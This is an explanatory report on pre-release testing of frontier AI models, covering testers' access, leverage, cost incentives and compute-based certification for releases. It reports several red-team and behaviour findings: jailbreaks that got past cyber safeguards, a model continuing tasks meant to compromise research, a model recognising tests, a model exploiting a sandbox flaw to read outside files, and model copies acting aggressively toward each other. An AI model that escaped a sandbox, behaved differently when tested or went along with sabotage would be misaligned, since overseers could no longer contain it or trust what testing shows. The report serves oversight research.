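# Testing frontier AI before release: how access, secret tests and computing power affect which models reach the market

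## What pre-release testing is and who does it

Pre-release testing examines an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer offers it to customers or the public. Testers try to establish what the model can do, whether its safeguards withstand attack, and how it behaves without close supervision. Developers do most of this work themselves, and government institutes, non-profit groups and private firms do the rest. These outside organisations are verifying bodies, which test a model or check the developer's claims about it.

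The testing concentrates on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model whose performance on a broad set of standard tests is no more than a year behind the state of the art. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) instead defines them by the computing power used in training. Belfield concedes that capability would be a more direct measure, but governments often discover it only once a model exists or is already on sale, whereas a developer can report the size of a training run before it begins. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a bill before the US Congress, also uses computing power, with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations that includes later fine-tuning.

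A model is stored as a file of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and which determine what the model produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Most leading American developers therefore keep the weights of their best models private.

### One model from training to release

A model that the American developer Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 is a useful example because the company described its testing at length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the kind of technical report that developers publish alongside a major model, covers one set of weights released under two names. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards on subjects such as hacking and biology, and anyone can buy access to it. Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to a small number of approved partners.

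Anthropic trained Mythos 5 in two stages. In pretraining, the model learned from a very large body of text, and in post-training, Anthropic shaped it into an assistant that behaved as the company wanted. During training, engineers saved snapshots, or working copies of the unfinished model. These are the earliest versions that outsiders can usefully test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, tested early snapshots of Mythos 5. Testing this early gives the developer time to act on the results, but the snapshot may differ from the model that customers eventually get.

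Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. For several of them it used a "helpful-only" version, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. One exercise paired six biologists with specialists in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a generalist biologist beat all three pairs with a plant disease specialist. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. During the testing, Anthropic also monitored its staff's daily work with the model and found at least one case in which parallel copies of the model, working on maths problems with shared resources, used aggressive tactics against one another.

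METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, also tested a snapshot of the model before the launch to judge whether it could automate AI research. METR worked through an API, which lets a user's software send requests to a model on somebody else's computers. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and the set was too easy to show the upper limit of its ability. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate projects lasting several weeks. It added that a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

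Anthropic made the decision to release. Its specialists wrote up their findings, colleagues commented, and an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, determined how the new model changed the company's published risk assessment. Anthropic writes that outside testers' results contribute to its risk determinations and launch decisions, which gives the testers influence but not a veto. AISI was still testing Fable 5's safeguards on the day Anthropic launched it.

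Outsiders can still intervene after a release, as they did with Fable 5. A report from Amazon described a way round one of the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* plays down the finding, saying that the technique reached only routine defensive security work, but the company trained a new filter that blocks it in over 99% of cases. Researchers from the US government's testing body then took part in testing, after the public had already had access to the model.

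### What an evaluation measures

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. They use "verification" more narrowly, for confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. Pre-release evaluations of a model mostly cover dangerous capabilities, the strength of safeguards, or the model's own behaviour.

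Tests of dangerous capability measure what a model could do for someone with bad intentions, so testers normally run them with the safeguards off. In one test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a set of known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and asked it to turn them into a working attack. The model made five attempts at each of 50 categories of crash and produced a full working attack in 221 of the 250 attempts, or 88.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, the company's best model on general sale until then, succeeded in 8.8%. The test was easier than attacking a real browser because it left out the process sandbox and some other defences.

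People who test safeguards assume the capability exists and ask how much effort it takes to reach it. They usually hire skilled people to attempt jailbreaks, which are prompts or software set-ups that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Within a few hours of receiving Fable 5's cyber safeguards, AISI's team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After roughly two more days, the team could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably extract a complete one. A public contest on a similar set of safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts and produced only two successful jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks. The two results are hard to compare because contestants had to complete a whole task, could not automate their attacks through an API, and could not rewind a conversation after a block.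 AISI also warned against treating the time its team took as a measure of how strong the safeguards were.

Behaviour is the hardest of these to test. Testers examine what the model tends to do when nobody has asked it to do harm, such as whether it deceives its users or ignores limits on its task. AISI placed Mythos 5 in the middle of tasks whose earlier steps already worked to compromise a piece of research, and the model carried on more often than earlier models did. Anthropic did not consider this actively dangerous because the model had not written those earlier steps itself. Testing behaviour is also difficult because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Mythos 5 showed more signs of this awareness than earlier models, so Anthropic used real company code in some tests to make them harder to tell from ordinary work.

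Testers can also find behaviour while testing for something else. One of the outside testers of the successor model, Mythos 5.1, saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the sealed-off environment meant to contain it) and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

### What the computing power is for

Training takes the largest single block of computing power. According to Belfield, a frontier training run lasts months and occupies a large share of the developer's machines. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-2.

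After training, running the model to get answers is called inference. Testing compute is the inference and any other computing used to test a model. A quiz with short answers needs little of it. Tests of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools, need much more, because each attempt can take hundreds of steps and testers must repeat it to get a reliable figure. For example, Anthropic ran one model on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in attacking the engine inside the Chrome browser. The run covered 41 vulnerabilities, with five attempts at each under each of two sets of conditions, for a total of 410 attempts of up to 300 turns.

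The amount spent on a test can change the result. In one of the two conditions, the software prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early, and the model's average rose from 10.44 to 10.75 of the 16 stages of an attack. This is a simple case of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. AISI also noted that its results for Mythos 5 would probably have been higher if the model had been allowed more tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A tester with too small a budget may therefore report a model as weaker than it is.

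After release, inference for customers becomes the main use of computing power. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives Fable 5's API price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Safeguards also use computing power. A light initial check screens all of Fable 5's traffic for signs of hacking and passes anything suspicious to a separate model that helps decide whether to block it.

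### Forms of release

"Release" covers several arrangements, and they leave the developer with very different amounts of control.

Developers most often release frontier models through hosted access. Customers use the model through a website, an app or an API, while the weights stay on machines that the developer controls or rents. The developer can add a filter, cut off a user or withdraw the model, so it can still partly fix a problem that testers find late.

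With selected-partner access, a developer hosts the model and lets only approved partners use it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for organisations that defend critical software, began in April 2026 with about 50 partners. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported plans to add about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking abilities only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic repeated the split between general and partner access with its next pair of models, putting Fable 5.1 on general sale and reserving Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Test results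 can thus affect the form of a release as well as its date.

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. People can then copy and share these open-weight models without the developer's involvement, and there is no practical way to recall them. For these models, a test before release matters more than any later one, because filters added afterwards do not reach the copies people already have.

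Finally, a developer can use a model inside the company. Brundage and colleagues count this as deployment whenever the system does economically relevant work, even if no outsider uses it, and they point out that internal use can also cause harm. Anthropic's engineers used Mythos 5 extensively before its launch. A rule that applies only to public release would not cover that use.

### The testing bodies

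The main government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federally funded part of the Commerce Department. It was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed by the Trump administration in 2025. When CAISI announced new agreements with developers in May 2026, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, and that developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI lacked permanent legal standing at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the government had finalized newer tests of hacking ability, which are also voluntary.

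Britain's AISI is a publicly funded government body that has had unusually deep access to some models, including non-public versions and details of how their safeguards work. It still depends on developers' consent. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release and launched the model without that testing (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

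The EU AI Office, a publicly funded part of the European Commission, has stronger legal backing. It supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission request access to a model for evaluation and fine a provider that refuses.

Non-profit evaluators such as METR, which relies mainly on donations, have no legal powers, so they depend on developers to show them unreleased models. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a METR employee, Rif Saurous, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers. The problem is worse for evaluators who work under contract to the companies they examine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*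 (2026) that evaluators had told her they must be careful if they want to be let back in.

A California law of September 2026, SB 813, lets the state designate qualified private auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). They must stay independent of the companies they assess, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author. No developer has to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that an audit can count in a company's favour if it is later sued over harm from its model, and that the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the designation criteria. The FRONTIER Act would create licensed IVOs at the federal level.

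New York launched its own testing programme in November 2026. More than 80 scientists will examine advanced AI systems using machines from Empire AI, the state's $500 million computing partnership with private backers. The researchers will have public computing power and no commercial tie to the developers. But according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, they can study only what the companies have made public, so they will not see a model before its release.

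## When testing gives power over a release

A bad test result does not stop a release by itself. Somebody has to act on it, and the developer has to have let the tester in beforehand. A verifying body has leverage if it can change whether, when or in what form a developer releases a model. The argument that testing can give it leverage has four premises:

1. The body can learn something about the model that the developer cannot fake.
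2. The finding has consequences.
3. The developer cannot easily release the model without the test.
4. Delaying or refusing the test costs the developer more than cooperating.

If all four conditions hold, a developer that wants to sell its model will submit to the test and will have to change its plans if the result is bad. There is a serious objection to each condition, and how much that objection matters depends on what kind of power the testing body is supposed to have.

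### Five degrees of power

A testing body with the least power can only advise the developer, who decides what to do about the findings. Advice can still change a model. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by AISI and CAISI found safety problems that developers fixed before launch. A law can also require companies to seek advice. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Great American AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would oblige frontier companies to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

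If the body can publish, its findings also reach customers, investors and journalists. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a study of how outside audits of AI could work, cites the drug company SuperGen, whose shares plummeted after the US drug regulator revealed that the company had overstated its cancer drug's safety and effectiveness. But a government can take this power away from its own testers. In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally.

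Most customers waited 13 days for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 because the US government asked the company to limit the initial release. OpenAI announced the model on 26 June 2026 but offered it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that CAISI then ran more tests and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The broad release came on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

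An authority that can block a release can withhold permission for as long as it likes, so it has options besides approval and refusal. Belfield suggests that a regulator could respond to a poor result by ordering more tests, stronger safeguards or further training on different data. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor prevent a release they think too dangerous.

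Recall means taking back a model that is already in use. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to pull two models offline, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Anthropic could recall them because they were not open-weight.

One organisation can run the tests while another holds these powers. A House of Commons committee wants this separation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Under its proposal, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept and AISI would supply the technical evidence. A new regulator could delay or prohibit releases and suspend services.

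### Findings that a developer cannot fake

A developer knows its model far better than an outside tester does, and it usually chooses which version the tester sees. It could provide a version with stronger safeguards than the one it sells, or switch off a safeguard the day after the test. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. Auditors need to know that the company has shown them everything important, because even a small act, such as carrying the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, can have large consequences. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits and judge that the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

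This objection is strong when a test finds no danger, but much weaker when it finds one. If testers get a model to write a working attack on a web browser, they can run the attack again for anyone who doubts them. If they fail, they may have run out of time or skill, or the developer may have given them a weaker model. The premise therefore holds fairly well for evidence of danger but only partly for evidence of safety. A rule that stops a release when testers find a specific danger can work with today's methods, whereas a rule that requires proof of safety depends on evidence that testers cannot yet supply with much confidence.

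### What can stand behind a finding

Law is the most direct source of consequences, but CAISI and AISI cannot impose fines as the European Commission can, so consequences in the United States and Britain depend on other pressures.

Governments are also customers, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that they require audits before buying AI services, especially for uses such as health and defence. A government's purchasing power can clearly hurt a developer. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the administration outlined a six-month phase-out of the government's use of its tools, according to Tom's Hardware. A federal judge called the designation "Orwellian". But governments can use purchasing power for many purposes besides safety, and this dispute was about what the company would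 let the military do, not about a failed safety test.

Liability protection rewards developers for taking part in testing. California's SB 813, for example, lets an audit count in a company's favour in court. But Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

Insurers could reward testing as well. Some have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies because they cannot estimate the risk, and audits could give them the data to price it. Businesses that build on a model would then have a financial reason to choose one that had passed an audit. But Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models, which many pre-release tests examine.

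Customers can sometimes force testing without any law. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) gives the example of networking equipment companies, which take their products to a laboratory at the University of New Hampshire to check that they work with other companies' devices. They do this because nobody will buy a WiFi hotspot that works with only some devices. A buyer would notice that fault within minutes, but the buyer of an AI model may never notice that it also helps criminals break into other people's computers, and has less reason to care. Kun concludes that neither market pressure nor law is currently strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable. Some developers hardly depend on customers at all. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not prioritize releasing products.

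That leaves reputation, which puts pressure on a developer only if people hear about the result. Car buyers can look up a model's crash-test results in a database run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an example that *Outsider Oversight* also uses. A confidential report to an AI developer creates no such pressure.

### The dispute over review without consequence

In May 2026, the White House was considering a review of new models that would not necessarily block any of them. Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that reviewing a model without consequence is not meaningful oversight, and objected that the companies under review would help design the process. Kun reaches a similar view from a general definition of accountability, under which a forum must be able to request information from somebody, discuss it with them and impose a sanction. Kun writes,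 "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Kun's example is the Magna Carta of 1215, which allowed four of 25 elected barons to bring a complaint to the king of England. The king had reason to listen because the 25 could enforce the charter with an army.

A tester who may report only to the developer has influence only where the developer's interests happen to match the public's, even if the tester knows exactly what a model will do in anybody's hands. If the tester finds that the model's main safeguard will fail within an afternoon, the developer will probably repair it, since the failure would embarrass the company and drive customers away. But suppose the tester finds that the model makes attacks on hospitals much easier, a repair will take three months, and a rival launches next week. The developer can ignore this finding, even though the evidence is just as good.

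Defenders of advisory testing reply that information alone changes decisions. They can point to flaws that developers repaired after AISI and CAISI found them. They can also point to an observation by the political scientist Mark Bovens, cited by Kun, that many organisations expect a bad evaluation and adjust their policies in advance. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* accepts the critics' distinction but adds that voluntary standards often become reference points for regulators and courts. A finding that carries no penalty today could therefore matter in a later lawsuit.

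AISI is the defenders' best example. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Formal powers cannot explain the difference, because neither body has regulatory powers. Transformer notes that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, more than three times its staff and closer links to the rest of its own government.

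The defenders are right about flaws that a developer can repair without losing much, and most of their evidence concerns such flaws. None of it shows a developer giving up a profitable release because a tester without powers advised it to. Part of the dispute is also over what counts as a sanction. Kun accepts that a group can hold a developer to account by publicising an audit, so publicity can serve as a sanction. On that view, a tester that publishes its results is imposing one, and CAISI lost its main sanction when the White House told it to stop publishing.

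The opposite thought experiment is an authority that can veto a release but has no evidence about the model. The veto would give it a great deal of power over whether a model is released, so every developer would engage with it. But it would have almost no power over how safe the model is, because it could not tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Making a model safer would not improve the chance of approval, so developers would do better to spend the money on lobbying.

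Some critics saw signs of this in the American government's decisions of June 2026. CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the order against Anthropic, according to Transformer, which describes a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, in The Indian Express, reported that OpenAI sent the government a list of proposed customers for GPT-5.6 but that the criteria for approving them were unclear. Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, calling the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Other critics told them that a system with no published criteria and no appeal lets a government favour some companies over others.

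### Releasing without the test

In the United States and Britain, a developer can usually release its model without government testing. The Next Web notes that CAISI cannot issue a subpoena or seek a court order, so a company that discovered dangerous capabilities in its own model could lawfully decline the test and launch the model. In September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's testing.

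A tester can also lose access because of someone other than the developer. According to reports that month, the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. By October, AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded that a country that relies on someone else's technology cannot assume any such arrangement will last.

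But the premise includes the word "easily", and a lawful release can still be difficult. OpenAI described its staggered launch of GPT-5.6 as voluntary, and it complied even though it disliked the process. All five major American developers have also agreed to CAISI's tests, so a refusal would stand out. This pressure lasts only as long as the government stays interested and developers expect to need its goodwill. A release gate in law would be firmer, as would Belfield's proposal to let only developers that accept oversight accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. Some models would escape either one.

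### What a developer weighs

Whether cooperation is worth it to the developer is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a review takes *d* days and that each day of waiting costs the developer *c*. There is a chance *q* that the review ends in an adverse finding that restricts the release, which would cost the developer *L*. If the developer refuses the review, there is a chance *r* that it suffers a penalty of size *S*. Cooperation also brings some benefit *B*, such as legal protection or the trust of customers. The value of an unrestricted release is the same whichever the developer chooses, so it cancels out. A developer that cares only about the expected cost cooperates when

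*d·c + q·L ≤ r·S + B*

The left side is the expected cost of going through the review, and the right side is the expected penalty the developer avoids plus the benefit it gains.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review takes 14 days and each day of delay costs the developer $5 million, for a total of $70 million. The developer also sees a 5% chance of a restriction that would cost it $1 billion, which adds an expected $50 million and brings the left side to $120 million. If it refuses, it faces a 10% chance of a $300 million penalty, or $30 million on average. Cooperation is worth another $40 million, so the right side is $70 million. Because the left side is larger, the developer refuses.

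The table below lists policies that could lead the developer to cooperate. The last column gives the value at which the developer would cooperate if all the other numbers stayed the same.

| Term | Starting value | Policies that change it | Value needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d*, days of delay | 14 | A deadline for the reviewer, more staff and testing compute | 4 |
| *c*, cost per day | $5 million | The same wait for every competitor | About $1.4 million |
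| *q*, chance of a restriction | 5% | Clear standards and early tests, so that the developer can fix problems first | 0 |
| *L*, loss if restricted | $1 billion | Milder remedies, such as an extra filter or release to selected partners | 0 |
| *r*, chance of a penalty for refusing | 10% | A legal duty to take part, with consistent enforcement | About 27% |
| *S*, size of the penalty | $300 million | Fines, loss of government contracts or loss of access to chips | $800 million |
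| *B*, benefit of cooperating | $40 million | Liability protection, cheaper insurance, preference in government purchasing | $90 million |

The rows for *q* and *L* show that two of the premises conflict. A finding has consequences only if *L* is large, but a large *L* gives developers a reason to avoid a voluntary test. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) argued similarly that turning AISI into a regulator would undermine AISI's position as a trusted technical body. The Commons committee's plan for a separate regulator only partly avoids the problem, because developers would know that AISI's evidence could reach the regulator, so *L* would still rise. The plan would work mainly by raising *r* and *S*, because the regulator could require independent verification and prohibit the release of any model that lacked it.

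A worse problem with voluntary testing is that the incentives that bring in developers with fairly safe models can fail to bring in the one whose model most needs a test. Developers know more about their own models than the tester does, so they have some idea of *q* in advance. Suppose another developer has the same costs but suspects that its model is dangerous and puts the chance of a restriction at 50%. Its left side is $570 million. Even if the $300 million penalty were certain, the right side would be only $340 million, and the developer would still refuse.

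A strict release gate deals with this by blocking the release if the developer refuses the test. If the release is worth $2 billion and the gate stops 90% of untested models, the expected loss from refusing, *r·S*, is $1.8 billion, and even the worried developer cooperates. The premise about releasing without the test is therefore closely tied to the one about costs, because refusing costs more when the gate is harder to get round.

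OpenAI's public reasons for delaying GPT-5.6 fit the right side of the inequality, because they are benefits of cooperating. OpenAI called the limited launch "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wanted to be a "reliable, dependable partner". The government had also just forced a competitor's models offline, which would have made a penalty for refusal easier to imagine, although OpenAI did not give this as a reason. The delay may have been less of a sacrifice than it looked, because OpenAI had planned to have human testers attack the model for two more weeks before launch, according to Roytburg and Nolan.

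Part of *B*, which the inequality treats as fixed, depends on how much people trust the tester. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) models users, developers and regulators as players in a game. Safe AI costs developers more to build, and in one version users decide whether to trust a system based on the regulator's public reputation. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who investigate developers' claims, and its regulator chooses between trusting developers and requiring verification before deployment. If customers think a tester is careless or under a company's influence, its approval is worth little to a developer, which makes *B* smaller.

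Developers also have to guess *r* and *S* when the rules are informal. The US government finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders could not look up what developers were expected to do, or whether refusing would have consequences for them.

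## Making access to computing power depend on test results

A developer needs computing power more than it needs a testing body's approval. Selling a frontier model to millions of people takes thousands of specialised chips, and a few companies own most of the data centres that house them. If the law barred those companies from hosting untested models on a large scale, a developer that skipped testing would struggle to sell its model.

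*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers, which run large numbers of AI chips for themselves or for customers, should act as intermediaries between regulators and developers. Governments already use airlines and banks in this way, requiring airlines to check passengers' identities and turn some passengers away, and banks to keep records that help stop illegal payments. Chips suit the purpose because inspectors can find and count them, and their owner can lock a customer out. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could, among other things, check that a frontier model has a licence or certificate and refuse to host one that lacks it.

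### From fingerprint to certificate

No government runs such a scheme for frontier models, but published proposals contain most of the parts. It could work like this:

1. The developer computes a fingerprint of the model and registers it with the authority in charge. The fingerprint is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula produces from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a different one. Nobody can work back from the hash to the weights, so registering it gives away no secrets.
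2. A verifying body tests the model. The machine running the tests computes the hash again, so the developer cannot register one model and submit another.
3. If the results are good enough, the authority signs a certificate that contains the hash, any conditions on the release and an expiry date.
4. The developer asks a cloud provider for enough chips to serve the public. As the model loads, the provider's software or the chip itself computes the hash and looks for a valid certificate. Without one, the model cannot run above a set scale.
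5. The check repeats while the model is in service, and the authority can withdraw the certificate if somebody discovers a new danger.

The fingerprint has to cover more than the weights. A hash of the weights alone would not distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, which differ only in their safeguards. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a fuller measurement, designed for public agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. The processor hashes the weights together with the software that runs them, the prompt template and the security settings. It then produces a signed report,

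*A = Sign(M ‖ nonce ‖ timestamp)*

where *M* is the combined hash and ‖ means that the items are joined together. The nonce is a number used only once, which stops anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. The signature comes from a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An independent verifier compares *M* with a list of approved hashes that the agency has already signed and placed in a public log, so the agency cannot quietly change later what counted as approved.

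A release gate would need an exception to the fourth step, because testers need machines to run the model before it can have a certificate, whoever supplies and pays for them. The authority would have to issue temporary permits for testing and make sure that developers did not use those permits to serve customers.

### What a cloud provider can check

Heim and colleagues rated cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible. Providers control the machines and already cut off accounts. But they found that a provider could act against one particular model only by looking at the customer's code or data, which providers promise not to do without permission except in narrow circumstances.

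Providers see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and often how much power the chips draw and how they communicate. From this they can estimate the amount of computing and probably distinguish large-scale training from inference, because a big training run keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with little traffic to the outside world. In one line of research that Heim and colleagues review, software identified with 95% accuracy which of ten model architectures a job was using. But the researchers had mostly generated the jobs themselves, and a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator. Even with perfect software of this kind, a provider would know only that a customer was serving some large model, not whether it was the model that had failed its test.

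A scheme that started today would therefore rely mostly on paperwork. The developer would declare which model it was going to serve and show the certificate, and the provider would check that the certificate was genuine. A developer that lied would probably get away with it until an employee or a customer noticed. In the earlier inequality, the threat of losing an account makes *S*, the penalty, very large, but does little to raise *r*, the chance of suffering it. A regulator might also hesitate to order the account closed, because that would take down the developer's older, certified models and cut off every business that depends on them.

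A release gate is easier to enforce on platforms where customers choose a model from the provider's own catalogue, such as Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, because the provider knows which model it is serving and can withhold that one alone. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of governing models while they run, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The table shows the ones that matter most for a release gate.

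| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Use in a release gate |
|---|---|---|
| Access control for each customer and deployment | Deployable | Withholding a model that has no certificate |
| Off-switch for a running deployment | Deployable | Acting on a withdrawn certificate |
| Reports of evaluation results | Deployable | Passing test results to the host, without proof that they are true |
| Signed evidence that a model ran in a sealed part of the chip | Near-term, about 2 to 3 years | Showing which model is being served |
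| Hardware certificate for each output | Needs research, about 5 to 10 years | Letting outsiders check which model wrote an answer |
| Mathematical proof of each computation | Needs research, about 5 to 10 years | The same, without revealing the model |

Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms are "deployable", which means only that a major provider already sells something a regulator could build on. Most of these products rely on the company running the model to be honest. Ansari found none that would be adequate against a company backed by a state's resources.

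### Hardware receipts

A hardware receipt would replace the developer's declaration with evidence from the chip. Many modern processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip can hash what it loads there and sign the result. If the hash from the test matches the hash from the data centre serving customers, the same model is running in both places. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that this method was one to four years away and called it very close to ready for production, but left open whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough. In September 2026, Ansari still estimated two to three years, and attributed the wait more to vendors' product decisions than to missing technology.

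Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips already support this kind of sealed computing, and Google rents out machines with it. But none of the four vendors in Ansari's review includes it in the service customers use to access its models. *Hardware-rooted attestation* often covers only a machine's startup software, and *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that confirming a particular version of a model takes extra engineering that many deployments lack. Somebody would also have to issue, store and cancel the signing keys, and according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), the infrastructure to do this for AI doesn't exist yet.

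Large models add a difficulty because they run across many chips at once. A developer could combine compliant chips in a cluster with others altered to hide what they do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that each compliant chip should check its neighbours' certificates before working with them.

A receipt only records what ran. To block an uncertified model, the chip would need a way to enforce the rule. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that inspects everything going in and out. This processor could require an unexpired licence for large computations, or let a model run only on approved devices with its safeguards in place. The chip would stop working if its owner missed a regular update, due perhaps every three months, and the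 device would erase its secret keys if someone forced the case open. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Chips already in data centres would not have the device, so a rule that relied on it would take years to cover most of the world's computing power. Whoever controlled the updates would also have considerable power over everybody else's AI.

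### Which models need a certificate

Testing every model would be wasteful, so the authority needs a quick way to pick out the ones that might be dangerous. Most existing rules use the amount of computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26. A cloud provider can check the developer's figure against the chips and hours it billed. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer might split training between two providers so that neither sees the total, so they want providers to monitor the rate of computing as well.

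Training compute is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. The small model's own training run may fall far below the threshold even though much of its ability came from the large model's training. A rule could count the compute used to train both models, as long as the developer discloses where the answers came from. Ansari also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways of staying under a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones. The FRONTIER Act's threshold counts later fine-tuning, so it would address some of these methods.

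Making access to computing power depend on test results would not deal with heavier use of computing power after training. Suppose a model produces a working cyberattack in 5% of attempts, and a program can check each attempt automatically. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Ansari suggests that repeated attempts and longer reasoning could give a model trained with 10^24 operations an ability that would otherwise take 10^26. The EU and US thresholds do not count computing power used in this way, so the model's position relative to them would not change.

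A hosting rule would catch part of what a training threshold misses. Fifty attempts use about 50 times as much computing power as one, so a popular service that works this way will stand out to its provider as a large user. A small distilled model takes little computing power to train or run, so it may fall below both limits. Both limits may also miss a criminal who needs 50 attempts at only one task. Ansari concludes that thresholds are useful for a first selection but are not enough on their own, and other researchers in the review want tests of capability alongside them. For a release gate, that could mean a short, inexpensive test for models below the threshold and a full examination for any that did surprisingly well.

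### What the law asks of cloud providers

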